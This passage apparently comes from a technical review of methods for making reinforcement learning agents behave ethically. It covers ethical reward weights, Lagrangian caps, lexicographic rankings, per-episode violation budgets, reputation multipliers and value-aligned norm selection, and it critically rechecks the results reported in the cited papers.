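4. Train the agents with this weight. If their returns match the reference, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

The weight in step 3 is

(latest task return − reference task return) / (reference moral return − latest moral return).

For agent 5, this is (−125.33 + 164.65) / (15.33 + 0.28), or 2.52. For agent 3, it is 2.11. The other three earned more task reward under the reference policies than in the selfish population, because donations kept them alive, so they set no higher requirement. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues rounded up to 2.6 and stopped after a single pass. (A separate illustration in their paper puts a weight of this kind at 1.59, but the formula gives 4.07 for the returns printed with it.)

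| Weight | Agent 3: task, moral | Agent 5: task, moral | All five survive | Box full at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (reference) | −137.98, 20.92 | −164.65, 15.33 | 100% | 96% |
| 0 | −92.82, −0.53 | −125.33, −0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.6 | −124.56, 20.93 | −138.02, 15.95 | 100% | 95% |

Survival rose from 0% to 100%, in a far larger world that agents could see only part of. In 1,000 simulations of 500 steps, the agents committed no unethical acts. That count is less informative than survival because it includes only taking from the box without needing to. The selfish agents seldom did this either, as their moral returns of −0.53 and −0.28 show. They failed by giving nothing, which the count doesn't record.

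*An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, also reports a smaller test. With three agents on a 16-by-16 grid and a weight of 2.8, all the agents again survived and none acted unethically.

The results give less support to the claim that 2.6 is close to the smallest sufficient weight. With that weight, agents 3 and 5 did better than the reference on both task and moral returns. The reference was therefore not the best ethical behaviour available, and the algorithm overestimated how much task return the agents would lose by behaving morally. If the final policies replace the reference in the formula, the weight falls to 0.78 for agent 5 and 1.48 for agent 3. The true minimum could still be higher, because untested policies might be hard to beat. But the algorithm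 only raises the weight, so it cannot correct an overestimate.

The comparison in step 3 also mixes two effects, because the selfish returns come from a population of five selfish agents. Agent 5's loss of 39 points therefore reflects the other four agents' behaviour as well as its own. The exact method avoids this by keeping the other four agents on their target policies.

### Who can set the rewards

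In these experiments, the researchers wrote the entire reward function for every agent. This is hard to reconcile with their justification for the method, which is that agents may have learning algorithms and preferences beyond the designer's control. For example, a delivery company might train its robots on its own reward function, perhaps for speed. If a city added moral points that the company's program didn't count, the robots would learn nothing from them.

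An outsider can change only what an agent's reward already measures. The city could fine the company for each pedestrian its robots hit, provided the company's reward includes money. A trading platform could charge lower fees for fair conduct. The moral reward then consists of payments and fines, which somebody has to fund and enforce. Mayoral Macau and colleagues give this cost as one reason to look for the smallest sufficient weight. If the agents keep learning after training, the payments must continue.

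Calculating the weight also requires information that an outsider rarely has. The city would need to know the company's task reward and discount factor, and have a model of the streets good enough to train robots in. A company that expected bonuses would have a motive to exaggerate how much it loses by behaving morally.

The method fits best where one organization controls both the agents and their training. In one such case, from Rodríguez Soto's thesis, a conversational agent that conducts surveys inside a video game is tasked with collecting as much information as possible. In an environment designed for the value of respect, it learned to ask its questions respectfully, at least with simulated players. A developer could use the method this way today, although it would then differ little from giving the agent a moral reward with a carefully chosen weight.

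### When the moral rewards are wrong

All the guarantees apply only to the moral reward as written. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that agents will maximize a mistaken or malicious reward just as they would a good one, and recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design of any real system.

The method can make such mistakes more harmful. If the weight is small and badly chosen, a faulty moral reward may have no effect, because the task reward outweighs it. The method instead finds a weight at which the moral reward always outweighs the task reward. If someone gave it the inverted fairness formula from the uHelp example, which rates the greediest members as the fairest, it would calculate a weight that made greed every member's best policy.

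An expert who read only the list of rewards could also miss an error. In the Ethical Gathering Game, rewarding donations and penalizing needless withdrawals both look right, and a bonus of 2.34 for a donation looks merely generous. To find the error, someone has to calculate what an agent can earn by withdrawing an apple and then donating it, or watch a trained agent take the same apple out of the box and put it back.

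## Weights, limits and rankings between moral and task goals

An ethical weight sets a penalty for violations, and an agent will still commit one if the gain in task reward is larger than the penalty. Other methods limit the number of violations or rank the moral goal above the task.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

Let R be the task reward that an agent collects in one episode and V the number of moral violations it commits. E[R] and E[V] are the averages over many episodes.

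| Method | The agent's goal |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise E[R] − w × E[V] |
| Cap on the average | Maximise E[R] while keeping E[V] ≤ d |
| Strict ranking | Make E[V] as small as possible and, among the policies that achieve this, maximise E[R] |
| Budget in every episode | Maximise E[u(R, V)], where u gives credit for R only if V ≤ k |

Engineers often enforce a cap with the Lagrangian method, which adjusts a price λ during training. The agent receives its task reward minus λ for each violation, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the price:

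λ ← λ + η × (average violations per episode − d),

where η is a small step size and λ cannot fall below zero. If the agent averages 0.9 violations and the cap is 0.5, the price rises. Once the average drops below the cap, the price falls again. The designer chooses how many violations to accept and the algorithm looks for the price, but at any moment the agent is still maximising a weighted sum.

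Researchers call a strict ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a ranking, unlike a cap, doesn't require the designer to know how safe an agent can be. If the safest policies average one violation, no policy can meet a cap of 0.5, but a ranking still selects those policies. If an agent could avoid all violations, a cap of 0.5 would still let it commit some.

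A weighted sum, a cap and a strict ranking depend only on averages. A per-episode budget scores each episode separately and then averages the scores. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use the formula

u(R, V) = σ(12 × (k + 0.5 − V)) × R − cV,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) acts as a smooth switch between 1 and 0. With a budget k of one, the switch is at 0.998 after one violation and 0.002 after two, so a second violation wipes out nearly all credit for the task. The extra charge c is 1 for each violation if the budget is one or more, and 10 if the budget is zero.

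### The same average from different episodes

Suppose two agents each play ten episodes and earn 35 points of task reward per episode. One agent commits one violation in every episode, while the other commits ten in a single episode and none in the rest.

| | One violation in each episode | Ten violations in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 35 − w | 35 − w |
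| Average u, budget of one | 33.9 | 30.5 |
| Average u, budget of zero | −9.9 | 21.4 |

The two agents score the same under any weight, and both meet a cap of one. A per-episode budget separates them, but their order depends on its size. The agent that spreads its violations out scores higher with a budget of one but far lower with a budget of zero, because every one of its episodes contains a violation.

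Singh and colleagues argue for judging each episode separately because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. They are right that it doesn't, but an average across episodes still counts all the harm. If each violation is the death of an animal, ten deaths add the same amount to the average whether they happen in one episode or across ten. The distribution matters when harm grows faster than the number of violations, as when an agent fells a whole forest instead of a few trees. It also matters when each episode affects different people. If a care robot mistreated one patient ten times, a hospital could hardly justify that by citing the nine patients it treated well.

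### A test in a survival game

Singh and colleagues compared these approaches in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. They designed three dilemmas in which acting unethically was supposed to earn more points:

- **No Killing.** Killing a harmless animal, such as a cow, is a violation. The agent can grow plants for food instead.
- **Sustainability.** Each unit of wood beyond eight in an episode is a violation.
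- **Proportional Force.** Killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away is a violation.

The study trained agents with five ethical weights, four caps and several per-episode budgets. It also tested a fixed penalty of 10 points, and in some versions of this setup the episode ended at the first or fourth violation. There were 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per configuration. All the agents then played the same version of the game, without penalties or early endings, while a detector counted every violation.

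To train an agent on a per-episode budget, the algorithm gives it the change in u at each step, and these changes add up to the episode's final score. Suppose an agent with a budget of one has collected 30 points. Its first kill lowers u by about 1.1, and its second lowers u by about 31. Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill is worth about 2.5 points of task reward, so only the first kill gains the agent more than it loses. The agent's observations must also include its running totals, which show whether it has used up its budget.

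On No Killing, an agent trained only on the task scored 37.1 and killed in 95% of its episodes. The strictest agents from each method almost never killed and scored about 31 or 32, so compliance cost roughly 16% of the score whichever method produced it. The methods differed when agents had some freedom to kill:

| Training | Average task return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
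|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average cap of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the per-episode budget stayed within it in almost every episode, but it still killed in about half of them, as the budget allowed.

The gap between the budget and the weighted sum overstates the effect of judging episodes separately. The weighted agent scored about a point more than the budget agent and killed nearly twice as often per step, so the two also differed in how they traded task reward against morality. With a penalty of 10, a weight of 0.1 subtracts one point per kill, and the next weight tested, 0.3, subtracts three. A kill was worth an estimated 2.5 points, so a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 might have produced a closer match. Another weighted agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged only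 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes.

The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison because its return and rate of killing were close to the budget agent's. Compared with that agent, the budget prevented about nine excessive episodes in a thousand, which is a real but small improvement.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the budget agent did better only because it could observe its running totals. They gave a weighted agent the same information, and its worst episodes remained similar to those of an ordinary weighted agent with nearly the same return. This suggests that the budget agent did better because of its training goal.

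### Why charts of averages cannot separate the methods

Researchers usually compare such agents by plotting average return against average violations. On this plot, all the methods in the Craftax test lie along the same curve, and the two agents in the ten-episode example would appear at the same point.

The curve marks the best available trade-offs between average return and average number of violations. Weighted sums already reach its corners, which belong to the convex hull that designers use to calculate the minimal ethical weight. A policy trained on a per-episode budget also has these two averages, so it cannot lie beyond the curve. At best it can match the weighted agents on both averages and distribute its violations differently. Singh and colleagues therefore say that if a method seemed to beat a weighted sum on this chart, the weighted sum had probably been tuned badly.

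For limits on long-run totals, such as an electricity allowance, they recommend judging by the average and using a simpler method, such as the Lagrangian.

### Weak spots in the test

The Sustainability results show the same pattern but are less reliable. At an average return of about 34.5, the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes and the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73. The budget agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. A single agent with more than one violation in 10% of episodes must average at least two in its worst tenth, so 1.14 is possible only as an average over seeds, with one seed producing most of the excess. Singh and colleagues report that one Sustainability seed collapsed.

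Proportional Force tested almost nothing, because even with no moral reward, the agent attacked distant creatures in only about 14 of every million steps. The rule was also crude, since it counted killing a distant archer as unprovoked even when the archer was shooting at the agent.

Learning a moral formula from examples did prove risky in this dilemma. Singh and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled comparisons to reproduce their own ranking of episodes. No episode in the Proportional Force data had more than one violation, so the network had no examples of how to score more. At a task return of 40, it rated an episode with three violations above one with a single violation. An agent trained on this network lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming any safer.

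With three seeds, the margins of error are also wide. Compared with the unconstrained agent, the budget agent's return was 2.9 ± 1.1 points lower and the Lagrangian agent's was 2.7 ± 1.7 points lower. It is therefore plausible that the budget reduces return no more than the Lagrangian method does, but the estimates are imprecise. The training formula is exact only without discounting, and Singh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which shifted returns by up to 3 or 4 points. All the tests had a single learning agent, and they leave social dilemmas to future work.

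### When a strict ranking is too rigid

If morality ranks strictly above the task, no amount of task reward can outweigh a moral violation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states that when safety is ranked first in this way and one outcome counts as critically unsafe, any chance of that outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one.

A delivery robot might have a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring somebody on each trip and no chance if it stays in the depot. If it ranks avoiding injury strictly above making deliveries, it never leaves. If it has to leave, it will take a detour of several hours to lower the risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. Most people accept small risks for large benefits, so a strict ranking misrepresents their values in such cases.

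The ranking works better when many policies are equally good morally, because the agent can then choose among them by how well they achieve the task. In the public civility game, for example, an agent can avoid hitting its neighbour in several ways and still choose the quickest. However, ties are rare when the agent estimates risks from experience. It will get slightly different estimates for two equally safe routes, and if it follows the ranking literally, it will choose between them based on noise.

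Skalse and colleagues therefore add a tolerance τ. In each state, their agent keeps the actions whose estimated moral return is within τ of the best and chooses among them by task return. They prove that the agent learns the correct policy if τ is positive but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. A designer usually can't know that difference in advance. With a larger τ, the eventual loss of moral return can reach

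τ / (1 − γ),

because the agent can give up a little at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to one moral point, which could be a whole violation.

Their guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may cause harm while it learns. Learning from recorded data avoids this risk. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a strict ranking in this setting, but its bound on excess violations depends on the size of the dataset and how well the data cover the situations the policy leads to.

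Designers can also require a certain level of moral return and let the agent pursue its task once it has reached that level. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman equation, which Q-learning uses to estimate the value of a state from the states that follow it, doesn't apply to this goal. Earlier algorithms for such thresholds were therefore heuristics without guarantees, and some produced agents that failed to reach their destination.

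### Turning ranked values into weights

People often rank several moral values along with the task. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to convert such a ranking into weights, so that an ordinary agent with a single reward learns the policy that the ranking favours. The paper treats the agent's task as the value of achievement and requires at least one moral value to rank above it.

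In their smallest example, an agent chooses once among four actions. Value 3 is the most important, followed by value 1, then value 2. The last two columns give weighted totals for two sets of weights, each listed in the order of values 1, 2 and 3. The first set is theirs, and the second is added here for comparison.

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Place in the ranking | Total with weights 3, 1, 4 | Total with weights 3, 1, 1 |
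|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | 4th | 15 | 18 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 2nd | 33 | 9 |
| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1st | 47 | 23 |
| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3rd | 26 | 20 |

Both sets of weights put a₃ first, so an agent that finds the best action will choose correctly with either. But the smaller weights put a₂ last, while the ranking puts it second.

The method can therefore work even though, as Shakerinava and colleagues note, no single number can reproduce a strict ranking in general. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues need the weights only to rank the best policy first, and they prove that such weights exist in every finite environment. They extend the proof for a single ethical weight. After finding a weight for two values, they treat the weighted sum as a single value and repeat the step with the next value up the ranking.

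To find the weights, their algorithm computes the policies on the convex hull and picks the one ranked first. It then solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem with only sums and fixed multipliers. The programme fixes the weight for achievement at 1 and finds positive weights that give the chosen policy a higher total than any other policy on the hull. Of the weights that meet this condition, it selects those that give the chosen policy the lowest total, to keep the designer's incentives small.

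The method was tested on a simulated car in a small grid of streets. The car earns 14 achievement points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It loses 10 comfort points for driving over a bump and 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian. Pedestrians choose their crossings at random. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement.

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
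|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only achievement | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Best under the ranking | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. A car trained by Q-learning with these weights learned to avoid all bumps and pedestrians, but lost four achievement points by doing so.

The weights look wrong, since safety ranks first but has the lowest weight. Hitting a pedestrian loses 5.5 points, while driving over a bump loses 7.5. This does no harm on the test map, because the best policy avoids both. But if a roadworks barrier forced the car to do one or the other, hitting the pedestrian would score higher. The designer would have to run the algorithm again for the new map.

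A larger safety weight would have avoided this with no drawback. The chosen policy never incurs a safety or comfort penalty, so its weighted total is 6 whatever those two weights are. In the linear programme, a safety weight of 0.55 was therefore no better than one of 55. Any increase in the safety weight would have kept the chosen policy ranked first.

Computing time limits the method more than the linear programme does. On a synthetic grid with one dimension per value and seven positions per dimension, the calculation took about 6 seconds for four values and nearly five hours for seven, almost all of it spent on the convex hull. The hull contains the best policy for every possible ranking, so a community that reorders its values can reuse it and get new weights in a fraction of a second. The later journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment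 with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the car's behaviour does change with the order of the values.

An organisation may not be able to agree on any ranking of its values. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose computing every Pareto-optimal protocol and letting the organisation's decision-makers choose. A protocol, such as a fire department's instructions for an emergency, is Pareto-optimal if no other protocol does better on one value without doing worse on another.

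This can offer compromises that no weights would select. Suppose that three protocols score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. With equal weights, each extreme averages 5 and the compromise averages 4, and unequal weights favour one of the extremes even more. Tossing a coin between the extremes would average 5 on both values, but one value would score 0 every time. People who want balance on each occasion would prefer the compromise.

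### Reputation as a multiplier

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) divides norms into mandatory norms, which cover safety and the law, and social norms. For mandatory norms, a rule-based program lists the permitted actions, and if the agent picks a forbidden one, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. Social norms come from a model trained on recorded behaviour. The agent can break social norms, but this lowers its reputation, a number q between 0 and 1 that scales its task reward.

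After each action, the system scores how closely the agent followed both groups of norms and takes the lower score, δ, which also lies between 0 and 1. It then updates the reputation:

new q = the smaller of q + α(e^q − 1) + 0.001 and δ.

A serious violation makes δ zero, so the agent loses its whole reputation at once. The agent regains it by complying, slowly at first and then faster. The number α sets the speed, so full recovery takes four compliant actions if α is 10 and 45 if α is 0.1.

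The system multiplies positive task rewards by q and negative ones by 2 − q. An agent with no reputation (q = 0) therefore gets no reward for success and double the negative rewards. Unlike an ethical weight, the penalty for losing reputation scales with the task rewards. If a designer multiplies all task rewards by ten, the penalty also rises tenfold.

Varys and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each other step. A social norm tells it to keep off the lawn. They compared the discounted returns of three routes:

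| Compliant actions needed to recover | Worst route across the lawn | Milder route across the lawn | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

If the agent's reputation recovers in four steps, it can cross the lawn and regain its reputation before the reward arrives. Going around the lawn is best only when recovery takes nine steps or more. How much an agent loses by breaking a norm therefore depends on when it next expects a large reward, not on how much harm the violation does. An agent whose reputation is already zero also loses little by breaking another norm, because the violation only delays its recovery.

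A second experiment used a traffic simulator, where a car had to cross a junction and give way to another vehicle. The mandatory norms were the speed limit and the safety rules. The social norms described how sharply drivers usually accelerate and brake, and a deviation of more than 1 km/h reduced the car's reputation to zero. The drivers in the training data took 217 to 225 time steps to cross.

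| Norms used | Typical crossing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory only | 150 | Legal, but accelerates abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Social only | 160 | Accelerates normally, then crosses without stopping |
| Both, with recovery in 15 actions | 200 | Breaks social norms to save time |
| Both, with recovery in 45 actions | 225 | Waits and drives like the drivers in the data |

A statistical test found no significant difference between the car that was forgiven most slowly and the recorded drivers. But those drivers were also simulated, using the same traffic model that enforced the safety rules. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot tell a considerate habit from a rude but legal one if both appear in the data. A car trained on data from a city where drivers routinely cut in would keep its full reputation when it did the same.

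## Choosing norms by the values they promote

Some researchers align the rules that govern agents instead of changing the agents themselves. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, point out that this suits platforms whose agents come from outside developers. The platform's owner cannot inspect the internals of those agents but can set the rules, and so needs a way to tell which rules promote a value.

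### Scoring a norm by its effects

Sierra and colleagues use their preferences between states of the world to score norms. In their model, a norm alters what happens when agents act. Without a tax, a salary of 1,000 raises a worker's savings by 1,000, and a 20% tax turns the same event into a rise of 800. The norm's alignment with a value is the average preference over all the steps that agents could take in the world with that norm:

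alignment = (sum of the preferences for each step on each path) / (number of steps).

A path is a sequence of steps, and there are usually too many to list, so Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 at random. They compare two norms by subtracting one norm's alignment from the other's.

Their repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 6 points each and a lone defector gets 9, shows the calculation. The norm is the graduated tax, which leaves 3 of a gain of 6 and 4 of a gain of 9, and the value is equality under the smaller-gap formula. Suppose that both agents have 6 points, A cooperates, and B is equally likely to cooperate or defect:

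| B's move | Totals without the tax | Score | Totals with the tax | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 12, 12 | 0 | 9, 9 | 0 |
| Defects | 6, 15 | −0.6 | 6, 10 | −0.4 |
| Average | | −0.3 | | −0.2 |

The tax improves alignment with equality by 0.1. Both averages are negative because the agents start out equal, so the gap between them can only widen and no norm could score above zero. Sierra and colleagues read a negative score as misalignment, but here only the difference between two norms is informative.

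Over a longer game, the difference nearly disappears. Suppose the agents start with nothing, A always cooperates, and B defects in five of ten rounds:

| Norm | A's total | B's total | Relative gap | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 30 | 75 | 0.60 | −0.060 |
| Flat tax of one third | 20 | 50 | 0.60 | −0.060 |
| Graduated tax | 15 | 35 | 0.57 | −0.057 |

The flat tax reduces every payoff by the same proportion, so it leaves the relative gap unchanged. The graduated tax narrows the gap slightly but takes at least half of each agent's points, because nobody gets the tax back. Sierra and colleagues published only the ranking of the norms, which doesn't show how small the top-ranked norm's effect was.

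They also reported that the three norms tied when both agents chose at random, and attributed this to such a society already being egalitarian. Their formula doesn't support this. Neither agent is ahead on average, but individual games still end unequally, and the graduated tax lowers the average final gap from about 0.28 to 0.23. That is a larger drop than when A always cooperates, from 0.59 to 0.56.

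### Scoring changes or scoring states

Under a measure of change, a norm that keeps things as they are scores 0, whether things are good or bad. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the formula for Markov decision processes and apply it to a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. The norm "always drive slowly" keeps the car safe and scores 0, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The measure ranks these two norms correctly, but a norm that kept a car permanently unsafe would also score 0. Barez and Torr list other limits, including that nobody can enumerate all the paths in a large environment and that they have not tested the measure empirically.

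Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, score the state after each step instead. Their equality score for totals x and y, based on the Gini index, is

1 − 2|x − y| / (x + y),

which is 1 for equal totals and −1 if one agent has everything. They kept the rules of the prisoner's dilemma fixed and varied the agents' strategies. If both agents always defect, the alignment with equality is 1. If one always cooperates and the other always defects, it is −1. The same rules can therefore get the best or the worst possible score, depending on who plays.

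This is a problem for the original formula, which treats all steps as equally likely. If a fine led every agent to cooperate, the formula would still count the defections that no longer happen. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real choices are not equally likely and suggest giving probable steps more weight. To set these weights, a designer needs a model of how the agents will respond to the norm.

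### Selecting norms from a list

A city council that receives hundreds of proposals from residents is unlikely to have such a model. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez et al., 2018) presents a method that needs no simulation. The decision-maker supplies a list of candidate norms, a ranking of values, and a rating from −1 to 1 for how strongly each norm demotes or promotes each value. The decision-maker also marks which norms contradict each other, which are interchangeable, and which are special cases of a more general norm. An acceptable set contains no contradictory or redundant norms.

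The method gives each value a score higher than the combined scores of the values directly below it. A norm's score u is the sum, over all values, of its rating multiplied by the value's score. To find the best set, the method assigns each norm i a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the set includes the norm and 0 if it doesn't. A solver then looks for the choice that maximises

u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃ + …

while keeping xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of norms that cannot appear together. The solver can also keep the total cost of the norms within a budget and favour sets that represent more of the proposals.

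These problems can become very slow to solve as the list of norms grows, but a commercial solver typically needed about four minutes or less for 5,000 norms. Handling that many would be enough for Parlement et Citoyens, a French public consultation website that had collected 1,411 proposals by November 2017.

The choice of norms depends heavily on the input, as an example from Serramia and colleagues shows. At an airport border, one norm lets all passengers cross freely, while others require all passengers, only locals or only visitors to fill in a form. The example ranks free movement above safety. Serramia and colleagues report that the best set combines free crossing with a form for locals or for visitors, which makes little sense as a border policy. The solver could choose this set only because the input did not mark the narrower form rules as incompatible with free crossing.

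The reported answer also contradicts their ratings, in which each form rule fully demotes free movement. If free movement is worth 2 and safety is worth 1, the free-crossing norm scores 2 − 1 = 1 and a form rule scores 1 − 2 = −1. Free crossing alone would therefore score 1, higher than the combination's score of 0.

### Ranking norms without numerical ratings

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that researchers often use such ratings but seldom formalise them. In *Value-aligned AI*, a short paper on the lessons of their work, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar say that decision-makers find the ratings hard to set and may introduce biases. They also warn about "mediocre norms", which promote only minor values. If the method adds up scores, several mediocre norms can outweigh one norm that promotes the most important value.

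They had already proposed an alternative in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). The decision-maker ranks the values and states only whether each norm promotes each value. A small version of the airport example has three norms:

- **Open crossing:** passengers may cross without showing documents. This promotes free movement.
- **Passport:** passengers must show a passport. This promotes safety.
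- **Security check:** passengers must pass a security check. This also promotes safety.

Open crossing contradicts the passport rule but is compatible with the security check. Free movement again ranks above safety, so open crossing ranks first and the other two norms tie for second place. The method counts how many norms of each rank a set contains and compares the counts in order, starting with the top rank. From best to worst, the sets are:

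| Set | Norms for free movement | Norms for safety | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 2 | No |
| Open crossing and passport | 1 | 1 | No |
| Open crossing and security check | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Open crossing | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Passport and security check | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Passport or security check alone | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The method therefore selects open crossing with a security check. Adding up scores of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety would give the same answer, by 3 to 2.

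The two methods disagree in the full example, where open crossing contradicts every safety norm. One method selects three compatible safety norms because their combined score of 3 exceeds open crossing's score of 2, even though free movement ranks above safety. The qualitative method selects open crossing.

This respects the stated priority, but it is as rigid as any strict ranking. To solve the selection problem, Serramia and colleagues convert the ranks back into weights, with 7 for open crossing and 1 for each of six safety norms, so even all six safety norms together cannot outweigh open crossing. A norm that made crossing the border only slightly easier would also get a weight of 7, because the input doesn't record how strongly a norm promotes a value.

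When values rank equally, the method still picks the largest acceptable set of norms. If free movement and safety matter equally, for example, it picks three safety norms over open crossing. A designer could therefore change the result by splitting one safety rule into three, without changing what happens at the border.

Serramia and colleagues leave the list of candidate norms to the policy-maker, who must know the field well enough to propose norms that are each acceptable alone. Neither version can select a norm that nobody listed.

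### Searching for tax rates and fines

Montes and Sierra give the computer more freedom. The designer writes norms with blank numbers, such as "each wealth group pays a tax of __%", and a search fills them in. They call this norm synthesis and demonstrate it in a simulated society of 200 agents, 10 of whom always try to evade tax. Each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the simulation sorts the agents into five equal groups by wealth and applies four norms:

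- a tax rate for each group;
- the share of the common fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%;
- the probability of catching an evader, up to 50%;
- the fine for a caught evader, on top of the unpaid tax.

The designer must also choose an indicator for each value. The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini index. Fairness here means that tax evaders end up poor, and its score is twice the share of evaders in the poorest group, minus 1. Both scores range from −1 to 1. A set of norms' alignment with a value is the average score for that value in the final state of 500 simulated runs of ten steps each.

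A genetic algorithm looks for the best numbers:

1. Fill in the blanks at random to create 100 sets of norms.
2. Simulate the society under each set and calculate its alignment.
3. Pick pairs of sets, favouring those with higher alignment, and blend their numbers to make new sets.
4. Replace the old sets with the new ones but keep the five best, and return to step 2.

The search needs only simulations, not a formula that links tax rates to equality. It stops when a set of norms scores above 0.9, after 50 rounds without progress, or after 500 rounds overall. The winning sets for equality and fairness both scored above 0.9, so they are good solutions but may not be the best. The equality norms, for example, returned 26% of the fund to the second-richest group and 20% to the poorest, which may be an accident of where the search stopped.

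### When equality and fairness pull apart

Montes and Sierra ran the search once for each value and twice for both together. One combined search maximised the product of the two scores, with a correction so that two negative scores could not produce a positive result. The other maximised whichever alignment was lower. The last two columns below translate the scores back into the indicators:

| Goal of the search | Equality | Fairness | Gini index | Evaders in the poorest group |
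|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.33 | 21% |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 0.03 | 36% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 97% |
| Product of both | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 87% |

The norms chosen for equality almost eliminated differences in wealth, but most evaders ended up among the richest agents. The norms chosen for fairness also made wealth more equal, although that was not their aim. Choosing norms for both values from the start gave somewhat worse results on each value than choosing for that value alone, but avoided a bad result on either.

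Few people would call the effects of the fairness norms fair. The norms took about 70% of the wealth of the two richest groups, where uncaught evaders tended to be, and gave most of it to the middle. The poorest group paid a tax of 1% and got back 2% of the fund, so agents who fell into it stayed there. That group has 40 members and the society has only 10 evaders, so at least 30 honest agents were stuck there too, but the fairness indicator does not count them.

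The search for the best compromise also unexpectedly divided the society into two classes, one with less than 50 units of wealth and one with more. Montes and Sierra concluded that this search was little better than maximising the product.

Each combined search returns a single compromise, and the designer sets the trade-off by choosing how to combine the scores. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) instead uses evolutionary algorithms that treat each value as a separate goal. Its model also allows agents to differ and includes their values as well as the system's.

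Such algorithms typically keep the Pareto-optimal sets of norms, recombine them as a genetic algorithm does, and return a list of options. All four winning sets in the table could be on such a list, because each one that does better on equality does worse on fairness. Somebody still has to choose among them, but can see what each choice gives up. With more values, one set less often beats another on every value, so the list tends to grow and becomes harder to use.

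### Which norm deserves the credit

A designer may want to know how much each norm in a winning set contributes to alignment. Montes and Sierra measure this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It adds the norms one at a time, records how much each one raises the alignment, and averages over every possible order. Norms not yet added stay at neutral settings, with no tax, no chance of catching evaders, no fine, and equal shares of the fund for all five groups.

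| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The credits for equality add up to 0.61, which is the rise from 0.34 to 0.95. Montes and Sierra infer that collecting the taxes is what evens out wealth.

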